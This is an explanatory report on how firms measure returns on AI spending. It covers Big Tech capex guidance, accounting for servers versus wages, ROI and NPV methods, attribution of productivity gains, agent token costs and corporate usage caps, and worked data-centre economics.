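# Return on investment from corporate AI spending: how firms measure it and whether margin pressure forces cuts elsewhere

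## AI spending and the ways of counting its return

Return on investment (ROI) is a company's gain from an investment relative to the amount it spent. Corporate spending on artificial intelligence (AI) comes in two kinds, and the return looks different for each. A few companies, called builders here, buy chips and servers, put up data centres to house them, and earn the money back by renting out the computing capacity or running their own products on it. Many more companies, called users here, buy or develop AI tools for their own work. For example, a bank might pay for a coding assistant, or an insurer might develop software that reads claims forms.

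A company can both build AI infrastructure and use AI in its own operations. Amazon, for example, builds data centres for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and uses AI and robots to speed up its deliveries. The return on each kind of spending has to be calculated separately, because a builder needs to find enough paying work for its machines before they wear out or become outdated, while a user needs to turn faster work into lower costs or higher revenue. Investors may want both to maintain margins and cash in the meantime, which raises the question of whether companies will cut jobs and other budgets.

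### How much builders and users spend

The builders' figures come mostly from their own guidance, the forecasts they give investors. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the October guidance of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft and got $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026. Capex is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as servers and buildings.

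| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The four companies spent over $210 billion of this in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

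Other totals for 2026 are higher because they count more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, arrived at "as much as $828 billion" by taking the top of each company's range and including as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In July, the financial data company FactSet put capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at the largest scale, near $800 billion. That estimate includes customer prepayments and finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026). A higher total may therefore reflect a different list of companies or treatment of leases rather than an increase in spending.

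Spending figures for the firms that use AI are less solid. Millions of firms buy AI, but few publish what they pay, so the usual source is a forecast by the research firm Gartner. Gartner forecasts worldwide AI spending of $2.7 trillion in 2026 (Kitson, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, 2026). In the November version of the forecast, infrastructure makes up $1.563 trillion of that (EconoTimes, *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). AI services such as consulting and integration come to $576 billion and AI software to $458 billion.

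Spending on services and software, a little over $1 trillion together, is the closest available estimate of spending by AI users, but it is rough because technology companies buy services and software too. Gartner also attributes part of the growth in software spending to vendors adding AI features to products their customers already have, so some of this money probably comes from contract renewals rather than decisions to invest in AI. Spending on AI agents and assistants, the category most people would picture, totals only $30 billion in 2026.

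One also cannot add the builders' capex to Gartner's total. Gartner's infrastructure line, as defined in May, includes devices, AI servers and the rental of AI computing over the internet (Gartner, 2026), so a server can be counted once when a cloud company buys it and again when a customer rents it. The forecast does support a rough ordering of spenders. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst responsible for it, said in May that technology companies and hyperscalers had driven the spending so far, while other enterprises had "yet to really flex their spending potential" and preferred small projects aimed at efficiency.

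### One purchase followed through the accounts

Builders and users of AI also record their spending in their accounts at different times, and much of the argument over AI and margins depends on this timing.

A hypothetical company has yearly revenue of $400 million and yearly running costs of $300 million, all paid in cash. This example leaves out tax, interest and any older equipment. The company's operating profit is $100 million, and its operating margin (operating profit divided by revenue) is 25%. Its operating cash flow, the cash the business generates before capital expenditure, is also $100 million.

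Now the company orders $60 million of servers and expects to use them for six years. It pays for them immediately, but because they will still be useful after the first year, accounting rules require it to spread the price over their useful life. The yearly charge against profit is called depreciation. If the servers are worth nothing after six years, it is $60 million divided by six, or $10 million. The company estimates the useful life itself, and investors dispute such estimates for AI chips.

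If the company spends the $60 million on extra wages instead, the money counts as an operating expense, which is a cost of running the business. The full amount normally reduces profit in the period when the company incurs it, rather than being spread over later periods.

| $ million | No extra spending | Servers, first year | Servers, each of years 2–6 | Wages, the year they are paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
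| Revenue | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Running costs | 300 | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Operating profit | 100 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Operating margin | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

Free cash flow, the last line, is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. It drops by $60 million in the first year whether the money goes to wages or servers. Operating profit drops by $60 million for the wages but only $10 million for the servers. Depreciation does not affect operating cash flow because recording it involves no payment. Over the six years, the servers reduce both profit and cash by $60 million, so only the timing differs.

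When a company buys servers every year, depreciation at first lags behind cash spending. If it orders $60 million of servers a year and depreciates them evenly over six years, depreciation is $10 million in the first year, $20 million in the second, and $60 million in the sixth, when it first equals the cash spent that year. If the orders grow every year, depreciation stays below spending for as long as the growth lasts.

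In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent far more on property and equipment than it recorded as depreciation. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports operating cash flow of $42.3 billion and purchases of property and equipment of $51.4 billion, which left free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Depreciation, which covered earlier purchases not yet written off and new equipment already in use, was only $8.4 billion. Compared with a year earlier, purchases grew 114%, depreciation 49% and operating income 30%. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, tax and similar items also contributed to the shortfall, absorbing $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

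Amazon's two measures have diverged even more. In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9%, the highest in its history, and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months. Neither figure proves whether AI spending pays. Any investment that earns its money in later years, even a good one, uses up cash at the start, and the operating margin during a building boom includes only a small share of the boom's cost.

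Like the company that paid wages, a company that subscribes to an AI service records an operating expense, which reduces its margin immediately. A firm that writes its own software can sometimes treat part of the development cost as an asset and spread it over time. The same server may therefore count as capex for the cloud company, where it first reduces free cash flow, and as a running cost for the customer, where it first reduces operating margin.

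The company in the table needs to save $10 million elsewhere to protect its operating profit in the year it buys the servers, but $60 million to protect its free cash flow. If it saves the $60 million by cutting wages, with no severance pay, free cash flow stays at $100 million and operating profit rises to $150 million. Payroll cuts that only offset the cash spent on servers therefore raise the margin in the first year. The company is invented, so the example doesn't show whether real companies behave this way. But "margin pressure" and "cash pressure" imply savings of very different sizes, though people often use the phrases interchangeably.

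### Four measures of return

Profit and free cash flow describe a whole company over a given period. Managers and investors use other measures to judge a single project or the capital invested in a business, and four of these come up often in arguments about AI.

**Return on investment** is the simplest.

ROI = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs, over a stated period

Return on investment (ROI) is the net gain per dollar spent over a given period. An ROI quoted without a period is nearly meaningless, because a project that costs $10 million and brings in $3 million a year has an ROI of −10% after three years and +80% after six.

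**Payback period** is the time until a project's cash benefits equal its cost. When the benefits are the same every year, the formula is:

Payback period = initial cost ÷ yearly cash benefit

A manager uses it to find out how long the money is at risk. It ignores everything that happens after the break-even date.

**Net present value** (NPV) is the value today of all the future cash that a project brings in, minus what it costs.

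NPV = −C₀ + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here C₀ is the initial cost, C₁ to Cₙ are the net cash benefits of each year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could earn on another investment of similar risk. At a rate of 10%, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents now. NPV is the amount, in dollars, by which the project makes the company richer if the forecasts are right. A positive NPV means the project is worth more than the alternative use of the money.

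**Return on invested capital** (ROIC) applies to a company or a division more often than to a single project.

ROIC = operating profit after tax ÷ invested capital

Invested capital is the money lenders and shareholders have tied up in the operating business. Investors compare the return on this capital (ROIC) with its cost to the company, which consists of interest and the return shareholders expect.

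The best project can differ from one measure to another, even when every calculation is correct. Three invented projects, with a discount rate of 10%, illustrate this.

| Project | Cost | Cash benefit | Payback period | ROI over the project's life | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year software contract, paid in advance | $10m | $6m a year for 2 years | **1.7 years** | 20% | $0.4m |
| Server cluster | $10m | $3m a year for 6 years | 3.3 years | 80% | **$3.1m** |
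| Invoice-checking tool | $1m | $0.5m a year for 6 years | 2.0 years | **200%** | $1.2m |

The software contract has the shortest payback because its benefits come early, although they then stop. The invoice tool has by far the highest ROI, but tripling $1 million adds less than a more modest gain on $10 million. If the company could run ten such tools, it should prefer them to the servers, but it usually cannot because it has only one accounts department.

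The NPV ranking depends on forecast cash flows and the choice of discount rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% reduces the server cluster's NPV to just below zero, while the invoice tool's NPV is still $0.7 million. Someone who thinks AI hardware is risky will choose a higher rate, so two analysts who agree on every cash flow can reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre.

ROIC rises as equipment depreciates, even if the equipment earns no more than before. Suppose the $60 million server order from the earlier example earns $12 million a year after depreciation, or $9 million after tax at 25%. In the first year that is a 15% return on the $60 million invested. By the start of the sixth year, depreciation has reduced the servers' value in the accounts to $10 million, so the same $9 million is a 90% return. A company in the middle of a building programme has newer equipment that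 has depreciated less, so its ROIC will look poor beside that of a company that stopped buying three years ago, even if every order earns the same.

### Why capex is not the same as AI spending

All four measures require a figure for what the AI cost, which outsiders do not have for the builders. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, used total capex because the companies "do not consistently disclose AI-specific investment". Executives say that AI demand drives most of the spending on data centres and servers, which is plausible but too imprecise for calculating a return.

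Amazon is the clearest case of a spending total that covers more than AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) pointed out that the company's $220 billion for 2026 also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter to AWS, so more than a third went elsewhere. AWS also sells plenty of ordinary storage and computing.

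Better disclosure would help only partly, because much of the infrastructure serves several purposes. About 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years and can house machines for Search or YouTube as easily as machines for AI. Revenue is also hard to attribute. Amazon told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services. If so, some of the return on AI chips is recorded as revenue from those services, and an accountant would have to decide how much of it to credit to AI.

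Capex also leaves out AI costs that count as operating expenses, such as electricity, most engineers' salaries and computing capacity rented by the hour. Because a builder's total capex includes some non-AI spending too, nobody outside the company can say how far the figure is above or below its actual AI spending. A user can work out its costs more easily, mostly by adding up its own invoices and staff hours, but has more trouble measuring the benefits.

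## How a firm measures the return on an internal AI tool

A firm can forecast the return on an internal AI tool before buying it, then measure the return after staff have used it for a while. The forecast goes into a business case, which managers use to decide whether to approve the spending. Steve Bailey, chief financial officer (CFO) of the dating-app company Match Group, told CFO Dive that any material spending on AI tools there now needs a business case showing cost savings or efficiency gains. Firms seem less careful about measuring the return afterward. According to Deloitte's *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence*, some department heads concentrate on winning the first approval, and some CFOs then keep funding the project without checking whether it met expectations.

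In both calculations, the firm first records how the work goes without the tool and adds up what the tool costs. It then estimates the improvement, works out how much of it the tool caused, and converts that part into money.

### The baseline and the full cost

The baseline is a record of the work before the tool arrives. For an insurer's claims department, it might be the number of claims each clerk settles in a week, the hours per claim and the share of claims that come back with errors. The firm should collect these figures before the rollout, because clerks who have used the tool for six months will not remember accurately how long a claim used to take.

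The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, written for public services but just as usable in a firm, covers two cases in which a baseline is hard to set. Some AI tools support work that people judge subjectively, such as drafting a legal memo, so the firm first has to decide what a good memo is. Other tools make possible work that nobody did before, so there may be nothing to compare it with. The guidance advises evaluators to decide early which few measures matter most and to look for data that existing systems already collect.

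The full cost includes much more than the licence fee. In *The big AI New Year's resolution for businesses in 2026* (Lazzaro, 2025), Manisha Khanna, a product manager at the analytics company SAS, says that customers see impressive demonstrations and then ask what the tool will cost in daily use, including computing, data infrastructure and skilled staff. Here is a first-year budget for an invented firm that gives an AI assistant to 1,000 office staff.

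| Item | Basis (illustrative) | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $30 a month per person | $360,000 |
| Usage charges | $40 a month per person, on average | $480,000 |
| Integration with the firm's files and software | One-off project | $300,000 |
| Training | 2 hours per person at $60 an hour | $120,000 |
| Checking of output by specialists | 3,000 hours at $60 an hour | $180,000 |
| Total | | $1,440,000 |

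The licences and usage charges come to $840 per person. Lexi Reese, whose company Lanai sells software for monitoring AI use, told Lazzaro that more than 300 customers spend between $590 and $1,400 per employee a year on AI tools, so the figure is within that range. The other $600 is easier to overlook, especially the training and checking, because no supplier bills the firm for its own staff's hours.

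A firm can also double-count the work of checking output. If an employee gets a draft an hour sooner but spends twenty minutes correcting it, the tool has saved forty minutes. The firm can subtract those twenty minutes from the time saved or add them to the cost, but it shouldn't do both. In this example, the time staff spend on corrections is subtracted from the time saved, and the $180,000 pays only for separate specialists who review samples of the output.

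### Estimating the benefit and attributing it to the tool

Most business cases for office tools start with the time they save. The British government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) sets out the usual method: list the jobs the tool will affect and the tasks within them, estimate how long staff now spend on those tasks and how much of that time AI would save, and multiply the saving by average salaries. It has similar formulas for other benefits, such as fewer mistakes, which it values at the number of errors avoided times the average cost of redoing the work. A firm that has already counted the hours saved on corrections shouldn't add that value again.

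The estimated saving depends heavily on the assumptions. If 70% of staff use the tool and it cuts the time they spend on a task by 15%, the firm saves 10.5% of the total time on that task. If 90% use it and it cuts their time by 30%, the saving is 27%. The framework therefore recommends working through a worst, a middle and a best case.

Once staff are using the tool, the firm can replace these assumptions with measurements. The harder problem is attribution, which means separating the tool's effects from what would have happened anyway. The common methods differ mainly in the comparison they use.

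| Method | What the firm compares | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates | Users' own impression of working with and without the tool | Users misjudge their time, and enthusiasts are likelier to answer. The result is probably too high. |
| Before and after | The same staff before and after the tool arrives | Everything else that changed counts as an effect of the tool. The error can go either way. |
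| Staggered rollout | The change among staff who have the tool and the change among staff still waiting for it | The first teams may already have been improving faster, which makes the result too high. |
| Random assignment | Staff who got the tool by lottery and staff who did not | The groups start out alike, but the comparison group may use AI anyway, which makes the result too low. |

Staff estimates cost almost nothing and are sometimes the only option for work that leaves no countable output. But they depend on what staff think the firm will do with the answers. Staff have a reason to report large savings if they like the tool and small ones if they fear for their jobs.

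The difference between the next two methods is clearest with numbers. Suppose the clerks in one office of an insurer settled 40 claims a week each before they got an AI tool and 50 afterwards. A before-and-after comparison credits the tool with 10 claims. But in a second office, which was still waiting for the tool, the weekly figure rose from 41 to 47 over the same months, perhaps because the claims were simpler. Statisticians call the better estimate a difference-in-differences:

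Effect = (50 − 40) − (47 − 41) = 4 claims a week

This assumes that without the tool both offices would have improved by the same amount. The firm can partly check this by seeing whether the two offices' results rose and fell together in earlier months. The assumption is likely to fail if managers gave the tool first to their most eager team, which is a natural choice.

A lottery removes that problem, and it is easier to run for software than for most investments because the firm can switch access on and off for each person. The British guidance describes three versions, in which the firm randomises who gets the tool, when they get it, or who gets encouragement and training to use it. Randomising the timing suits a firm that plans to give everyone the tool eventually, since it only has to choose the order by lot.

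A firm can randomise encouragement even when everyone already has access, but it must then divide the difference in output by the difference in use. Suppose 60% of the encouraged clerks use the tool and 40% of the others do, and the encouraged group settles an average of one more claim per person a week. Only the extra 20% of clerks can have produced that difference, so the tool's average effect on each of them is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 claims a week. This calculation is wrong if the training also made clerks faster in ways unrelated to the tool.

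Even in a randomised trial, staff without the tool may use a private AI account or borrow a colleague's prompts. It can therefore be better to randomise whole teams or sites, although this leaves fewer units to compare and makes the result less precise. The tool may also change during the trial. If the supplier replaces the underlying model two months into a six-month trial, the firm measures a mixture of two products. According to the guidance, evaluators should therefore specify which model they tested and repeat the evaluation as the system changes.

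### From saved hours to money: an illustrative case

Suppose the invented firm has done all this and finds that the assistant saves each of its 1,000 staff 2 hours a week, after subtracting the time they themselves spend correcting its output. They work 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time costs the firm $60.

1,000 × 2 × 46 × $60 = $5.52 million

None of this $5.52 million is in the firm's accounts yet, because staff salaries have not changed. The firm gains only the share that becomes lower costs or higher revenue, called the realisation rate. Whether the tool pays depends on this rate and the first-year cost of $1.44 million.

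| Realisation rate | Benefit | Net gain | ROI in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.52m | $4.08m | 283% |
| 50% | $2.76m | $1.32m | 92% |
| 30% | $1.66m | $0.22m | 15% |
| 26% | $1.44m | $0 | 0% |
| 20% | $1.10m | −$0.34m | −23% |

The break-even rate is the cost divided by the value of the time, 1.44 ÷ 5.52, or about 26%. Anyone who builds a business case by multiplying hours by salary assumes a rate of 100%, usually without saying so.

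The break-even rate is also sensitive to errors in the earlier steps. If the firm relied on staff estimates and the true saving is 1 hour a week, the time is worth $2.76 million and the firm needs to turn 52% of it into cash to break even. If the hours are right but usage charges turn out four times as high, the first-year cost doubles to $2.88 million and the break-even rate is again 52%. With both errors, the rate is 104%, so the tool would lose money even if the firm turned all the saved time into cash.

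The return improves after the first year because integration and training are mostly first-year costs. Without them the tool costs $1.02 million a year, and a firm with a realisation rate of 20% makes a small gain in every later year. If the price and the saving stay the same, the firm recovers the first year's loss at the end of the fifth year, but that is a strong assumption for an AI product.

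What counts as realised depends partly on the definition. *The Government Efficiency Framework*, another British manual, defines efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending. The Digital and Data Benefits framework separates the two in its estimate of £6.3 billion in potential annual savings from AI in the civil service, of which £1.1 billion is cost reductions and £5.2 billion is productivity gains. Extra output from a public service can be worth having even if nobody pays for it, but a company needs a customer for it. An accounting firm that prepares tax returns 10% faster earns more only if it finds more clients or does the same work with less overtime.

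So a finance department may do better to start from its own budget lines. Suppose the invented firm finds that, compared with what it would have spent without the tool, it paid $500,000 less in overtime and $700,000 less to contractors, and avoided $300,000 in new hiring costs. These savings total $1.5 million, which gives a realisation rate of 27% and an ROI of 4%. The firm didn't need to count saved hours to find the savings, but it still had to establish what it would have spent without the tool.

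This works poorly for assistants that help everyone a little. Michael Bradshaw, who runs the data and AI practice at the IT services company Kyndryl, told Lazzaro that agents help him go through his mail and asked how he should translate that into a business outcome. When a thousand people each save a few minutes at a time, the savings rarely appear in any single budget line.

### Why the cost of AI agents is hard to forecast

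The $40 a month for usage is the least certain figure in the invented firm's budget. A conventional software licence costs the same however much the employee uses it, but suppliers increasingly charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. The leading models cost several dollars per million tokens, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian puts its engineers on an AI budget*. At that price, a chatbot's answer to one question costs very little, but the bill can be large for an agent, which is software that lets a model carry out a task over many rounds, for example by reading files, editing code and running tests.

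Agents use so many tokens because the software typically sends the model the whole history of the task again in each round. If every round adds k tokens to the history, a task of n rounds requires

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. With 5,000 tokens added per round, a task of 20 rounds takes about 1 million tokens and a task of 40 rounds about 4 million. At $5 per million that is roughly $5 and $20, so twice as many rounds cost nearly four times as much. Suppliers usually give a discount on text the model has already processed, which reduces the difference, but nobody knows the number of rounds in advance.

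In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much costs vary by running eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human ratings of difficulty did little to predict token use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, and all of them underestimated it.

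Spending more did not reliably produce a better result. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them solved, and the customer still pays for those tokens. All eight models date from 2025, so current ones may waste less. The way staff write instructions also affects spending. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that token spending rose by 29.7% when full task specifications were cut down to plain descriptions of the problem.

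It is hard to quote a price for one task because the cost varies between runs, but much of that variation should average out over thousands of tasks. A yearly budget depends more on how many people use agents, how much work they give them and how the supplier charges, all of which changed in 2026. PYMNTS's *Rising AI Adoption Is Driving Up Enterprise Costs* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved its enterprise customers from a fee of up to $200 a month per user, which included a set amount of discounted usage, to a flat fee plus a charge for the computing they use. A software contract adviser estimated that this could double or triple the cost for some customers. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) says that agents have tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token collapsed.

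Uber has the best-documented overrun. A few months into 2026, its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that surging use of coding tools, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, had exhausted the year's AI budget, as Bratton reported in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer who used two tools up to the limit would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States. The cap is generous, but it gives the finance department a maximum to plan with.

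Other companies set their limits at very different levels:

- Atlassian, a software company, gives its research and development staff between $500 and $2,000 a month depending on their role, The Next Web reported.
- Apple lowered the limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day in October and was considering $100 for some teams, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Even $200 a day allows about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days, nearly three times Uber's limit for one tool.
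- The consulting firm Accenture pays for $29 of Claude per person a month from central funds and charges the rest to project budgets, according to a leaked memo that Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, discusses. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach.

According to leaked documents in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month in at least one case.

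Such stories probably make overruns look more common than they are. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, talked to more than 50 corporate customers and concluded that the trouble at Uber and Meta came from poor incentives and lax oversight that they did not find elsewhere. Most of the companies had a cap, but at many of them most employees stayed well below it. In data they cite from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, yearly AI spending per employee is $136 at the median customer, about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. The monthly figure of $7,500 per employee often reported in the press, including in Constantin's article, therefore describes roughly the top 1% of Ramp's customers. Huang and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue and expects that revenue to keep growing, but the skew in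 the Ramp data doesn't depend on their forecast.

A similar skew within one firm can weaken its business case. If 50 of the invented firm's 1,000 employees start using coding agents and each adds $1,500 a month to the bill, the yearly cost rises by $900,000 to $2.34 million, and the break-even realisation rate rises from 26% to 42%. Those 50 people may well produce enough extra work to justify the added cost, but the firm would have to calculate their return separately, since an average over all 1,000 staff would hide it.

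A cap protects the budget, but it can stop valuable work as easily as waste. A large American airline that Huang and colleagues talked to does something closer to an ROI calculation. Its finance team sets aside part of the revenue it expects from each project for expenses, and that allowance now has to cover tokens as well as travel and contractors.

### Why usage figures do not measure return

Many firms have tracked AI by how much their employees use it, because the software records users, prompts and tokens automatically. According to The Decoder, a leaderboard at Meta showed that more than 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some left agents running for hours just to raise their totals. Amazon had a similar ranking. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies dropped the tracking after employees used AI for useless tasks. Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president,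 asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

Tokens are a cost in the ROI formula, so a ranking by tokens is a ranking by expense. It would measure return only if using more tokens reliably produced more valuable work, and Bai and colleagues found no such relationship in their experiments, even for clearly defined programming tasks. The return also depends on what the tokens are used for. At Accenture, converting PDFs into presentation slides was a large source of token use, according to a leaked recording described in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026). This may save someone half an hour of tedious work, but the value of the slides is hard to determine.

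The share of code that AI writes looks more like a measure of output, but it has the same weakness. *Uber Burned Through Its 2026 AI Budget in Four Months* (CloudEagle, 2026), a software vendor's article, reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month and that AI generated 70% of the code they committed. Yet *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a senior Uber executive said AI wasn't producing clear productivity gains to match its cost. Both reports can be true because the 70% figure doesn't measure whether engineers finished more features, whether reviewers spent longer checking code, or whether any customer paid more as a result.

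Even high use can't show that a tool has paid off, but a firm still needs the adoption rate to estimate the tool's benefit. Low use can also show that a tool has failed, because a licence that nobody uses earns nothing.

### How many firms track returns, and whether it helps

Good counts of how many firms measure their returns properly are hard to find. The most informative recent survey is by Gartner (2026), which questioned 1,303 people between January and April at organisations with yearly revenue of at least $50 million. About 11% of the organisations did not know what the respondent's own function, such as finance or IT, had spent on AI in 2025, so they could not calculate a return. Of the functional leaders, 85% planned to spend more on AI in 2026, after putting an average of 12% of their budgets into it in 2025.

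Gartner also compared organisations by how they manage AI projects. Its "high performers" constantly track the ROI of their AI projects, manage them as a portfolio, and regularly move money away from weak ones or stop them. These organisations reported positive returns on 81% of their projects. Low performers did not know the return on 29% of theirs.

The 81% and 29% figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things, and Gartner's announcement doesn't include the share of low performers' initiatives that paid off. Tracking would also account for part of any gap in reported success, because it turns unknown returns into known ones. A firm that doesn't know the return on 29% of its initiatives can report a positive return on at most 71%, even if all of them make money.

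The definition of a high performer is another complication, because it includes stopping weak projects. Suppose a firm starts 20 projects, 10 pay off, and it cancels 8 of the rest. If it counts only the 12 still running, 10 of them, or 83%, have a positive return. Cancelling the 8 saved whatever they would have gone on to cost, which is a real benefit of tracking, but the 83% leaves out the money already spent on them.

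Good firms may simply track more, since a company with reliable data and competent managers is likely to both choose better projects and measure them. Causation could also run the other way, because managers whose projects are doing well have more reason to measure them and show the results. The returns are also self-reported, so an 81% success rate may include many weak estimates made by multiplying hours by salary.

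There is still reason to think that tracking helps, because firms seem to have money in the wrong places. In IT, leaders most often pursued AI for detecting cyberattacks (54%), automating the service desk (54%) and generating code (44%). The uses for which the largest shares reported positive returns were managing IT assets and costs (40%), producing synthetic data (28%) and generating code (23%). A firm that measured its own projects could notice such a mismatch and move the money. However, some of the difference may only reflect what is easy to measure, because the saving from a cancelled software licence shows up in the accounts at once, while the damage avoided by detecting an attack does not appear there.

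The survey is decent evidence that firms that track their AI projects know more about them, but weak evidence about how much tracking raises the return. Firms could get better evidence by testing tracking the way they test the tools themselves. A large company could randomly choose some divisions to start strict tracking a year before the others, then compare each division's profit on all its AI spending, including projects it later cancelled.

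## How the return on an AI data centre is calculated

A company that rents out computing capacity earns revenue directly from its customers, so it doesn't have to convert saved hours into money. But it pays for the building and the chips before it earns anything, so its estimated return depends on forecasts of demand and prices for years ahead.

### The parts of the calculation

A hypothetical data centre costs $1 billion. The builder spends $350 million on the building, cooling and electrical equipment, and $650 million on 20,000 AI chips and the servers and networking they need. These proportions are realistic. Servers and networking took about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that roughly two-thirds of its capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors.

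The yearly revenue is the product of four numbers:

Revenue = chips × hours in the year × utilisation × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of installed capacity that is doing paid or useful work. If it is 80% and customers pay $2.85 an hour for each chip, the first year's revenue is

20,000 × 8,760 × 0.80 × $2.85 ≈ $400 million

Running the site costs $120 million a year. If the chips, servers and cooling draw 30 megawatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power accounts for about $21 million of that. The other $99 million pays for staff, repairs, network connections, insurance and property tax. All these prices are assumptions chosen to give convenient totals, and the example leaves out interest and other taxes.

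The builder expects to use the site for six years and assumes it will have no resale value after that. It discounts future cash at 10% a year. If revenue holds steady, the site brings in $280 million a year after running costs. Six years of that cash is worth $1,219 million today. Subtracting the upfront cost of $1 billion gives a net present value (NPV) of about +$219 million.

If revenue falls by 15% a year, the same data centre loses money:

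| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 340 | 289 | 246 | 209 | 177 | 1,661 |
| Running costs | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 720 |
| Net cash | 280 | 220 | 169 | 126 | 89 | 57 | 941 |
| Value today at 10% | 255 | 182 | 127 | 86 | 55 | 32 | 737 |

The cash flows are worth $737 million today, which gives a net present value of about −$263 million. The builder breaks even if revenue falls by about 6% a year.

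The discount rate matters less than whether revenue holds up. If revenue is steady, the NPV stays positive up to a discount rate of about 17%. If revenue falls 15% a year, the site takes in only $941 million over its life, which doesn't cover its cost even at a discount rate of zero.

### Why revenue per chip falls, and what else changes the result

Revenue per chip tends to fall because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Microsoft said its own Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet, which means the same work costs about 23% less. A customer who can choose between old and new machines will want a similar discount on the old ones. When capacity is scarce, customers don't have that choice, so the owner of old chips can keep charging the old price.

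Better software lets a data centre's owner produce more tokens from each chip. Microsoft also said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistants since the start of the year. If the price per token halves while software doubles the number of tokens each chip produces, a company that charges by the token earns the same revenue per chip. The calculation should therefore use the rate at which revenue per chip falls, which can be much slower than the widely reported fall in token prices.

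Here is how other changes affect the NPV of the example:

| Change to the example | NPV, steady revenue | NPV, revenue falling 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$219m | −$263m |
| Building worth $250m after six years | +$361m | −$122m |
| Building worth its full cost of $350m after six years | +$417m | −$66m |
| Electricity price doubles | +$128m | −$355m |
| Utilisation of 65% instead of 80% | −$107m | −$499m |
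| Site opens a year late, chips retire on the original date | −$35m | −$518m |
| Customer signs a fixed price for the first three years | +$219m | −$130m |
| Customer signs a fixed price for the first five years | +$219m | +$94m |

Assuming that nothing is left after six years is pessimistic, since a building with a power connection can house the next generation of chips. But the project with falling revenue loses money even if the building keeps its full value. For the project to break even, the building would have to be worth $466 million at the end, a third more than it cost. A glut of computing that pushes down rents also pushes down the value of data centres, so the building would be hard to sell or reuse at a good price when the builder needs to.

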